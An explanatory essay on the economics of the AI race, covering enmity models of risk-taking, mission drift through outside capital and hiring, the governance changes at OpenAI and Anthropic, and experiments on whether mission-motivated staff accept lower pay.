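The condition above treats every outcome without a catastrophe as equally good, but many people in the race disagree. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy," according to *OpenAI email archives*. That worry would apply even if the AI did exactly what DeepMind wanted.

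*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls this attitude enmity and shows how it leads to risk-taking. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a team with *e* = 0.4, which regards a rival's success as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

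Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2. It would then win the race and have nearly an *s* − 0.2 chance of getting the full prize. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team won't try to overtake as long as

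*s* − 0.2 ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.2/*e*. The leader therefore chooses that level of safety, or 1 if 0.2/*e* is higher than 1.

With enmity (*e*) of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If the teams think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. AI labs regularly publish their models' test scores, so they have some idea of their own and their rivals' capabilities.

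Enmity toward a rival is different from distrust of its safety, although the same person can feel both. Anthropic's founders reportedly thought OpenAI's leaders were too relaxed about safety, which is distrust, and were the wrong people to control the technology, which is closer to enmity. If a lab's leaders feel only distrust, they should be happy to see the rival win once it becomes careful. They also have little reason to cut corners, because they want to win only to be more careful than the rival.

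Suppose the lab in the starting case can skip tests, which would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent but also raise its system's risk from 10 to 16 percent. Leaving out δ, which is the same either way, the overall chance of catastrophe would rise from 17 to 18 percent. A lab that only wants to avoid a catastrophe will therefore run the tests. A lab with enmity of 0.5 counts a rival's success as worth half of its own, so skipping the tests raises its expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.62.

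A mission to benefit humanity could lead a lab to care about who wins the race or to put safety ahead of winning. Emails that OpenAI published show both attitudes. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship," and that Musk's own desire for control worried them too. Four months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and that it wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race.

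Some kinds of enmity are easier to reduce than others. Bova and colleagues study an agreement under which the winner of the race gives part of its profits to good causes. If the teams value those causes as much as their own profits, pledging a quarter of the prize lowers effective enmity from 0.4 to 0.3. With a lead of 0.2, that cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to about 33 percent, and pledging half the prize eliminates it. Such a pledge would help with a lab that mainly fears losing money, but the model assumes that the prize can be divided. A promised share of the profits won't do much to reassure someone who fears a dictatorship. Personal contact might help more, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that labs would become less hostile if they worked together on safety.

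### Paying to keep something from a rival

Enmity can also make a race expensive. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes sales in which a buyer harms everyone who doesn't get the object. Its motivating example was the nuclear missiles Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but both gave Ukraine large sums or debt relief as it gave them up, because they feared who else might get them.

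Suppose two labs each value being first at $10 billion, and each would lose $30 billion if the other got there first. A lab that expects its rival to win if it drops out will spend up to $40 billion, four times what being first is worth to it. Dropping out doesn't protect it, because the harm comes from the other lab's success. Jehiel and colleagues make the same assumption about buyers in an auction, who can't "escape to the moon," and it fits a lab that thinks a careless rival could endanger everyone.

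In this example it would be best if neither lab got the object, because the winner would gain $10 billion and the loser would lose $30 billion. The seller would also prefer this outcome, because it could collect $30 billion from each lab for promising not to sell, which is $20 billion more in total than it could make by selling. But nobody owns the technology that AI labs are racing to build, so nobody can sell them a promise to withhold it.

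The labs could instead agree to stay away. Jehiel and colleagues point out that such a boycott would make every buyer better off, since nobody would pay or suffer the harm. But if everyone else stays away, any one buyer can get the object for slightly less than they value it, so each has a reason to break the agreement.

Fear of a rival doesn't always justify competing, however. A companion paper, *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996), finds that some buyers do best by staying out of an auction, even though they will still suffer the harm from a rival's purchase. What each buyer will pay depends on who else is bidding, so a buyer can make matters worse for itself by joining. The same could be true of a lab whose presence mostly makes the leading labs hurry.

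### Labs judge their own carefulness

The labs' argument depends on each lab's own comparison of the risks of continuing and pausing. In the starting case, continuing is safer only if the risk from the lab's own system is below about 13 percent. A lab that believes its risk is 10 percent when it is actually 15 percent will race when it should pause, and it will race harder the more it cares about safety.

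A lab has plenty of reasons to misjudge how careful it is. Matuschak objects that Anthropic's essay never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. Anthropic concedes that its forecast of rapid progress may be "biased by our work on AI development," but this concession covers only the forecast. A lab could be right that powerful AI is coming soon and still be wrong about its own carefulness.

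The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) suggests how such a mistake could spread through an organization. People in his model care about how the future looks to them now, so they are tempted to ignore bad news even though doing so leads to worse decisions. The temptation grows when their colleagues' denial makes the outcome worse for everyone, because the truth becomes more painful to face, and so denial spreads. If their colleagues' optimism instead improves the outcome, the truth is easier to accept, which limits how far denial spreads.

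Suppose a researcher at an AI lab sees a worrying test result. If her managers take such results seriously, they will probably fix the problem, so she can admit it to herself without much distress. If they ignore such results, admitting it means believing that the lab is doing something dangerous and that she can't stop it, so she may prefer to decide that the test was flawed. *Groupthink* concludes that both realism and delusion spread in this way from leaders to the people below them. It also identifies a tension in how organizations treat dissent. In this example, the lab needs people who will report bad results, but those people make everyone else feel worse.

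A mission may increase the temptation to deny that the work is dangerous. Someone who joined a lab for the money can admit the danger and still get paid, while someone who joined to make AI safe would have to admit that their last few years of work had done harm. But people who care about safety also have more reason to find out the truth, and Bénabou's model doesn't establish which effect is stronger at an AI lab.

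The history of the labs is also a little suspicious. Altman wanted to build advanced AI before Google did, Anthropic's founders thought they would be more careful than OpenAI, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start a lab devoted to safety. Perhaps each new lab really was more careful than the one before, but the same pattern would appear if founders generally thought too highly of themselves.

Outsiders don't agree on who is careful either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed." They might think it is careless, or they might just expect it to win the race. Only carelessness would undermine Anthropic's claim to be the safer developer. If Anthropic is careful and likely to win, *q* is high, and the case for continuing is stronger, provided that some other lab would otherwise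 build something worse.

None of this makes the labs' argument invalid. If a lab is much more careful than its rivals, has a good chance of winning and doesn't speed them up much, then pausing while they continued would increase the danger, even if its leaders believe this for self-serving reasons. Critics can have self-serving reasons too. Someone who has quit a lab in protest, or built a career on opposing one, would also find it painful to learn that the lab was reducing the risk.

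The possibility of bias is a reason to get estimates from people with less at stake. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, which could help check its estimate of *r*ₛ. An evaluator would find it much harder to check δ, because δ depends on how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic.

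## The view that growth and outside capital wear the mission away

A founder may sincerely intend to pause if AI becomes too dangerous, but may no longer be able to when that happens. Building frontier models requires money from outside investors and thousands of new employees, and neither group need share the founder's values. On this view, a lab can drift from its mission even if its founders' values never change.

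### Shareholders who sell

Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a company can lose its mission in a takeover even if most of its shareholders want to keep it. They call this "amoral drift."

Suppose shares in a careful company trade at $100 and would be worth $150 to an owner who dropped its precautions. A bidder offers $120 for every share, whether or not he ends up with a majority, and says that if he does get one, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. An investor with 1,000 shares would give up $50,000 to avoid being responsible for the takeover, so she would refuse his $20,000 premium if the decision were hers alone.

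But she is one of many shareholders, and the chance that her shares decide the outcome is perhaps 1 in 10,000, which reduces her expected moral cost to $5. If the bid succeeds without her, holding out costs her $10,000, because she gets $110 a share instead of $120. If it fails, she could have sold at $120 and bought her shares back at $100. She therefore sells regardless of what she expects the others to do, and they do the same. Her expected moral cost would exceed even the smaller gain from selling only if her chance of deciding the outcome were above 20 percent.

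A vote would turn out differently. A shareholder's vote matters only if it is decisive, so she considers all the harm her choice would do when deciding how to cast it. Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that can make $100 without polluting, or $150 with pollution that does $60 of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who counts that harm at more than five-sixths of its dollar value will vote for the clean option.

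Takeovers push companies only toward profit. Someone who bought the polluting company for $150 and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100, so everyone who wants it cleaned up would rather someone else took the $50 loss. A board that understands this may drop some precautions itself before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales think that many boards also mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, which can cause the same drift without a bidder.

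They concede that this kind of takeover has largely disappeared in the United States. Delaware law now makes it very hard to force out holdouts at a lower price. Most companies can also adopt a "poison pill," which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake and in effect forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Shareholders also don't always want more profit. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder campaigns on social and environmental issues, some of them for actions that may lower a company's market value.

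Hart and Zingales (2017) also question the common belief that competition drives out good behavior. Suppose a product costs $6 to make carelessly and $8 to make carefully. At a price of $10, being careful costs the company $2 of profit on each unit. If the price falls to $7, a careful company has to close, but it gives up only the $1 per unit it could have made by being careless. Owners with the same conscience are therefore more likely to do the right thing when it loses them less money. This is discouraging for AI labs, since it suggests that pausing gets harder as the business becomes more profitable. The argument also leaves out managers and workers who want the company to survive for its own sake, as Hart and Zingales acknowledge.

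### Staff and suppliers who hold shares

A frontier lab is harder to take over than most companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts how Altman immediately rejected a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI from a group led by Elon Musk in February 2025. But the chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have been guarding against the wrong people. They weakened their outside shareholders, then gave large stakes to their staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders because they hold a large claim on the firm's future profits without being traditional shareholders.

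Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The shares change what the recipients want the company to do. Suppose a risky launch has a 70 percent chance of doubling a lab's value and a 30 percent chance of ruining it. An engineer who only draws a salary gains nothing if the value doubles and loses her job if the lab fails, so she would rather wait. If she also holds $5 million of shares, the launch would gain her $2 million on average, and she may well be in favor. The same applies to a supplier that takes shares instead of cash.

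Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary shareholders, who can do little except vote or sell. Engineers can quit and a cloud provider can switch off its servers. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of computing credits, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses this power to explain why OpenAI's board had to take Altman back within days of dismissing him in November 2023. The chapter presents this explanation as speculation. It is plausible, but staff may have wanted their chief executive back for reasons other than money.

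This problem is easier to describe than to fix. A lab could give staff extra shares for meeting safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and that person would control everyone's pay. Shares that vest in three years also won't influence a researcher whose work might cause harm in fifteen.

Another proposal is to borrow money on terms that penalize the owners for abandoning the mission. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion borrows $10 billion at low interest, and the debt converts into a tenth of the company's shares if the lab drops its mission. Dropping it would cost the existing owners $50 billion in shares and save them $10 billion in debt, a net loss of $40 billion. The lab could also use the loan to pay staff and suppliers in cash, so that fewer of them became superstakeholders. But it would need lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and *Amoral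 Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts there are enough of them to fund frontier AI.

Suppliers' interests may be changing. A company that leases computers to a lab for cash is more like a lender than a shareholder, and lenders usually prefer cautious borrowers. But Anthropic can't pay its suppliers what it has promised unless its sales keep growing, so suppliers would have little reason to welcome a long pause.

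### What happens when a lab hires quickly

Suppose a lab has 500 staff, 80 percent of whom are motivated agents. It grows to 5,000, and 30 percent of the newcomers are motivated. The lab now has 400 motivated veterans and 1,350 motivated recruits, who together make up 35 percent of the staff. Motivated agents have become a minority even though nobody has left or stopped believing in the mission.

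Newcomers might adopt the veterans' values, or veterans might adopt the newcomers'. Besley, Ghatak and Linchuan Xu (2025) model which is more likely. Ghatak describes the main results in his lecture, and *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak 2023) works through an earlier version of the model in detail.

The firm in the model cares only about profit. Each period it can pay a fixed cost to pursue a mission, for example by using a cleaner technology, and motivated staff work harder if it does. The mission pays for itself only if enough staff are motivated. Some staff leave each period. Their replacements all arrive selfish, then learn from their colleagues and are more likely to imitate those who earn more. If the firm has a mission, motivated workers put in more effort and earn more bonuses, so newcomers tend to copy them. If it has none, motivated workers are a little disheartened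 and earn less, so newcomers tend to copy the selfish ones.

Let μ be the motivated share of the staff, ρ the share replaced each period, and *G* the chance that a newcomer with a motivated mentor directly takes on the mentor's values. Newcomers whom mentoring doesn't sway may still follow the majority around them. Adding up all the cases gives next period's motivated share:

μ + ρ × μ × (1 − μ) × (2*G* − 1).

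The share grows if *G* is above one-half, which happens when the firm has a mission, and shrinks if *G* is below one-half.

Suppose the firm replaces 20 percent of its staff each year, and the mission pays for itself if at least half of all staff are motivated. Let *G* be 0.75 with the mission and 0.25 without it. A firm that starts with 60 percent motivated staff keeps the mission, reaches 62.4 percent the next year and passes 90 percent after 18 years. One that starts with 40 percent drops the mission, falls to 37.6 percent and is below 10 percent after 18 years. In the long run either everyone is motivated or nobody is, and two firms that start almost alike can end up with opposite results.

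The lab whose motivated share fell to 35 percent through hiring is below this threshold, and what happens next depends on whom it hires. Besley and Ghatak extend the model to allow some recruits to arrive motivated and stay that way. With the same numbers, if 30 percent of recruits are like this, the motivated share starts to recover even though the firm has dropped the mission. It passes one-half after about nine years, and the firm then takes the mission up again. Nine years is a very long time in an industry where Anthropic is only five years old. If only 10 percent of recruits arrive motivated, the share settles at about 22 percent and the mission never returns.

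A founder who personally values the mission can keep it going while the motivated staff are still in the minority. Even a successor who cares only about profit will keep the mission if the founder leaves after they pass the threshold, because by then it is profitable, but will drop it if she leaves earlier. Besley and Ghatak cited the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which seemed to have kept its ethical stance after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. The example is less convincing now, because Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2024, accusing it of trying to silence the brand's political statements, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest the following year.

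In this model, commercial success makes the mission easier to keep. When each worker's output is worth more, the extra effort of motivated staff is worth more too, so the firm needs fewer of them to justify the mission. Ghatak adds that the firm has to be patient, because the benefits build up slowly. A founder with secure control can wait longer than one who needs to raise money every year.

Not every model has a point of no return. Cabrales and Hauk (2026), in *Optimally designing purpose and meaning at work*, treat purpose as something a firm builds up by investing in it, much like equipment. Their model has a unique equilibrium, which suggests that a firm could rebuild a purpose it had let run down if doing so were profitable. Nobody has measured the motivated share at any AI lab, so we can't tell which model fits better.

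Neither model gives much reason to expect a lab to pause. In both, a firm keeps a mission only because it makes the staff more productive, and only while that gain is worth more than the mission costs. A firm might adopt a cleaner technology or offer free lunches on those terms, but a frontier lab probably wouldn't halt for six months, even if every employee were motivated, unless its owners cared about safety themselves.

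### Evidence from hospitals and microfinance

The evidence from older industries is weaker than the models, and some of it contradicts the way people cite it.

In the early 1990s, California began to pay hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Duggan compared how public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded. The nonprofits responded to the money as strongly as the for-profits. Both drew the poor patients who had become profitable away from public hospitals and left the unprofitable ones behind. The nonprofits mostly added the extra revenue to their financial assets, and Duggan found no sign that poor patients became healthier. Public hospitals hardly responded, because the local governments that owned them took back the extra revenue.

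The nonprofit hospitals took in more poor patients, but only the profitable ones. Ghatak's summary, that nonprofits shifted toward "less needy" patients, makes it sound as if they turned away the poor. Duggan's study is strong evidence that legal form alone doesn't make managers indifferent to money. It is weaker evidence of mission drift, because the hospitals had no outside investors and Duggan didn't show that they had ever behaved differently.

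Microfinance is a closer match, because many organizations that make small loans to poor people began as charities and later took commercial money. For these lenders, drift would probably mean making larger loans to better-off customers. A 2009 study by Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm compared nonprofit lenders with shareholder-owned ones and found no significant difference in how well they reached customers. Ghatak incorrectly cites the study as finding that commercialization caused drift.

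Mersland and Strøm tested for drift more directly in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), which followed lenders in many countries over 11 years. Their main measure was average loan size, since poorer people borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were moving into cities, away from women, or away from group lending. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted toward cities or individual borrowers. But average loan size did tend to rise with profit per customer and with costs. Pursuing higher profits could therefore lead a lender to drift, while cutting costs could help it keep serving the poor.

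This is mildly encouraging for AI labs, since it suggests that an industry can take commercial money for a decade without abandoning its customers. However, a microfinance lender can often make money from the same small loans that serve its mission, while a lab that pauses gives up sales.

### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since it began as a nonprofit in 2015, and both times investors got better terms. The nonprofit relied on donations, and its original certificate of incorporation said that it would fund research and share the resulting technology openly "when applicable."

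In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control so that it could sell stakes to investors. Most of its staff moved to the subsidiary and received equity. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to think of an investment as being "in the spirit of a donation." It also excluded them from any commercial rights to artificial general intelligence, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

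A cap like this does not reduce the pressure for profit until investors get near it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times its investment would have let it earn $1.3 trillion. Below that amount, it would have gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as any other shareholder.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would get a significant stake but give up control. Former employees and others objected, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

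The change that took effect in October 2025 replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, the right to more shares if the company's value rises enough, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. Under a new agreement announced the same day, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence.

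Removing the cap has probably cost the Foundation nothing so far, because Microsoft's stake was worth only about an eighth of the $1.3 trillion cap at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, Microsoft's 27 percent would be worth $2.7 trillion, and under the old terms the $1.4 trillion above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI created the cap for this case, in which AI becomes so valuable that its profits ought to belong to everyone.

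OpenAI is in less of a hurry to go public. Altman said in September 2026 that it had delayed its plans for a listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### Anthropic's growth and listing

Anthropic has kept the same legal form since it was founded, but its size and ownership have changed a lot. The table lists some of its funding rounds.

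| Date | Event | Amount raised | Value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 | First funding round (Series A) | $124 million | Not announced |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing and private sale | $107.3 billion | About $1.76 trillion after the first day |

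The figures up to February 2026 come from the company's announcements at the time, and the Series H figures come from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. NPR reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The company's value fell within days, and Nolan wrote on November 28 that it had slipped closer to $1 trillion.

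Some of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its concerns. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a large donor to AI safety causes, bought a stake of about 8 percent before it went bankrupt. Its estate sold the shares to institutional investors in 2024 for $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from Augment, a marketplace for private company shares. The same page puts Amazon's commitments to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones. Ownership has therefore moved from people who cared about the mission toward people who may not, though Bankman-Fried, now in prison for fraud, is an example of a mission-driven owner who was not trustworthy.

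The workforce has grown too, from a small group of researchers, most of them from the AI safety community, to about 5,300 people. According to NPR, employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven co-founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Either way, employees are superstakeholders on a scale few companies have matched.

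A listing could ease or increase the pressure on employees who own shares. Anthropic's share price now reacts to its decisions, and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that a fall would give investors a reason to push back against costly safety measures. But employees can also sell more easily, and non-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. An employee who has sold most of her shares and invested the money elsewhere loses much less from a pause than one whose entire fortune is in the company. If the Harvard chapter is right about superstakeholders, Anthropic may be most vulnerable in the first few years after listing, before its staff have had much chance to sell.

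### Does the money also make a pause easier?

The labs' main reply is that frontier safety research needs frontier models, which need capital. Amodei went further on the day of the listing. According to NPR, he promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that being financially stronger increased the company's resolve.

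He has a point. Shareholders, unlike lenders, can't ask for their money back. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion it raised before the listing. The proceeds of the listing should bring its cash to more than $230 billion. A lab that had to raise money every few months would find it much harder to stop.

But Anthropic's computing commitments, at roughly $800 billion, are more than three times its cash. Whether a lab can afford to pause depends on how much money it has relative to what it has committed to spend, and the growth that brought in Anthropic's cash also led it to make those commitments. A smaller lab with $20 billion in cash and $10 billion in commitments could pause for longer, though it might not have a frontier model to pause.

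Founders can also take investors' money without giving up control. Hart and Zingales list several ways to do this, including special shares with extra votes, which Google and Facebook used. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through their own special share. This should protect the lab from the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe, but the mission would still depend on the founders, who may change their minds and will eventually have to hand over to someone else.

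A charitable foundation can outlast its founder. The brewer Carlsberg has one as a large shareholder. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research finding that companies with such an owner, which are more common in Europe than in America, do relatively well financially and may be better at resisting short-term pressure. The OpenAI Foundation could turn out to be another example. Hart and Zingales are less hopeful about founders who fill an ordinary company's board with like-minded people, because that also makes it hard to remove bad managers.

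The hardest reply to assess is that a lab may change its policies because it has learned something. A promise made in 2018 could look foolish in 2026 for good reasons. A single change can't show whether a lab is learning or drifting from its mission, but a series of changes is more informative, because a lab that is learning should sometimes make its rules stricter.

Suppose that when a drifting lab revises a safety rule, it loosens it nine times out of ten, while a lab that is learning loosens it only half the time. Someone who starts out undecided should put the chance of drift at 64 percent after one loosening, and at 85 percent after three in a row. (These odds are illustrative, and they assume that the three revisions are independent.)

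OpenAI's legal restructurings are weaker evidence than that. Its leaders had learned that frontier AI would cost billions of dollars, and a lab that learned this would have looked for investors whether or not its mission was drifting. The creation of the capped-profit company in 2019 is therefore little evidence either way. The December 2024 proposal gives more reason to suspect drift. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough capital, and the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Under outside pressure, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control, and investors kept funding the company anyway.

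## What staff who share the mission do in practice

The optimistic view depends heavily on a lab's staff. On this view, people who join because they care about safety will work for less than rivals offer and press their managers to stop when the danger gets too high. Skeptics expect the same people to argue for carrying on, either because they think a careful lab has to win or because they own a lot of its stock. Economists have often tested whether a mission can replace pay, but they have hardly studied whether motivated staff would tell an employer to stop.

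### Does a mission replace pay?

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of belief in the mission produce the same effort. *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards 2013) tested this online with 42 employees of the German branch of a humanitarian organization. Each employee chose an effort level from 1 to 15. Higher effort deducted more points, but a student playing the employer paid them a piece rate for each unit of effort, and each unit also produced a donation. In one treatment the donation went to an aid project the employee had picked, usually from their organization's list, and in the other it went to a local theater project.

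| Piece rate | Effort if purely selfish | Effort for the theater | Effort for the aid project | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 0.4 |

The employees worked harder for the cause they cared about more, as the model predicts. But the model predicts the same difference at every piece rate, and at the highest rate the difference almost disappears. Gerhards thinks high pay crowded out their motivation. If that also happens at AI labs, a mission raises effort least where salaries are highest. The student employers paid more, not less, when the donation went to the aid project, apparently because they liked the cause themselves.

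The result also held with 72 students in place of the employees. But the published version, Gerhards's *The incentive effects of missions* (2015), adds a third experiment, in which people played repeatedly with changing partners and the mission had no effect.

At the lowest piece rate, the employees put in about four more units of effort than a selfish person would, even for the theater project, which was unconnected to their work. Some of that may have been kindness to the student, who also gained from their effort. But the result fits with Cassar's *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (2019), which compared donations to a charity the worker chose, donations to a charity someone else chose, and no donation. Donations to either charity raised effort, and employers who didn't care about the cause took advantage by offering lower piece rates. It made no difference who had chosen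 the charity.

This makes it hard to infer a lab's willingness to pause from its staff's idealism. A researcher who would be just as happy using AI to cure diseases might accept lower pay for "the benefit of humanity" without having strong views about when to stop.

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, randomly assigned 207 students to spend 15 minutes preparing campaign letters for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney during the 2012 presidential election. Students who got their preferred candidate finished 72 percent more letters than those who got the other one, and about a third of the mismatched students finished none. Paying by the letter made much more difference to the mismatched students, raising their output by 86 percent, compared with 13 percent among students who liked their candidate.

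Most of the gap came from the mismatched students producing less. Compared with students who didn't care much about either candidate, matched students produced about a quarter more and mismatched students 43 percent less. A pause could create such mismatches at a lab overnight. If an indifferent workforce produces 100 units of work, one split evenly between people who love the new mission and people who hate it would produce only about 91. Carpenter and Gong found that piece rates recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to a mismatch, so money would help, but the lab would have to find it just when its revenue had stopped growing.

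Researchers choose which lab to join, so experiments that let people choose their job are more relevant than ones that assign it. In *Pro-Social Missions and Worker Motivation*, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2012) found that, on average, people in a laboratory worked no harder when they could pick their job's mission. They then let people choose between a job with their preferred mission and one without it. Roughly a third chose the job with the mission even when it cost them money, and those people worked substantially harder. *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* describes a similar result from a field experiment with 246 short-term workers. Those who had chosen the charitable job outperformed those randomly assigned to it by about half a standard deviation.

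These results support the optimistic view, but only if people have to give something up to choose the mission. *Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations* argues from a series of experiments that low pay can help such organizations by attracting people who perform and cooperate better. A lab that pays some of the highest salaries in the world can no longer screen applicants this way. Anthropic's interview question about the stock falling to zero looks like an easy substitute for low pay.

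Burbano (2016), in *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, tested how much pay people will give up by recruiting workers for short jobs on two online marketplaces and telling some of them about the employer's good works. In one marketplace this lowered the pay they asked for by 44 percent. According to Cassar and Meier's *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (2018), the average reduction in the other was 12 percent and only marginally significant, though the best workers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. There is no particular reason to think that either percentage carries over from short online jobs to AI researchers, but if they did, a researcher with an outside offer of $3 million a year would give up about $1.3 million at the higher rate and $360,000 at the lower.

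A social mission can also attract more applicants. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real firm and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. Cassar and Meier report that 26 percent more people were interested in the job when it benefited underprivileged children, and that the mission attracted more productive workers. They also describe research on management consultants, who accepted lower pay while working on projects for nonprofits and were about 30 percent less likely to leave their firm afterward. The consultants are closer to AI researchers in skill and pay than the job seekers are, but those who joined the projects may have been more loyal to begin with.

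List and Momeni employed more than 3,000 workers and found that 20 percent more of them shirked their main duty when the employer added a charitable element to the job. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse. Someone at a lab might similarly feel that working for the careful company is enough, and so not object when it takes a risk. That is speculation, and other research on employee misconduct suggests the opposite.

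None of these experiments involved workers with shares worth millions. Gerhards's employees earned about 17 euros each, and Carpenter and Gong's students less than $26. The experiments also measured how hard people worked for a mission, not whether they would show restraint. By that measure, an engineer who works all night to finish a frontier model because she thinks a careful lab has to win would count as highly motivated.

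### Offers, refusals and retention

Anthropic doesn't rely on its mission alone to recruit staff. It was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers in late 2026, according to Fore, and its prospectus calls competition for staff "exceptionally intense." Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. Aline Lerner, whose company sells interview preparation, says the expense makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sums suggest that many applicants are thinking about money.

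The best-known refusals came in the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to hire researchers from other labs. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers. Amodei said in July that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, and that Anthropic wouldn't raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers. Both men gain from making their staff look loyal, and neither published a count of offers and refusals.

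Turning down a job offer is also weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Andrew Tulloch was a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had started that year. Safety was not the lab's sole purpose. He reportedly turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed, but joined Meta in October.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way around. SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses its data on workers' careers to help them recruit, so it benefits from attention to its numbers, though this gives it no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

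The move from OpenAI to Anthropic is the more suggestive of these findings, because staff at both labs held shares that were rising quickly. It is consistent with researchers preferring the lab that talks more about safety, but they may also have preferred a younger company with more room for its shares to grow. DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic at keeping people, although it had no legal structure to protect its mission. Some of its British staff reportedly had contracts that stopped them from joining a rival for up to a year, which would help explain its retention.

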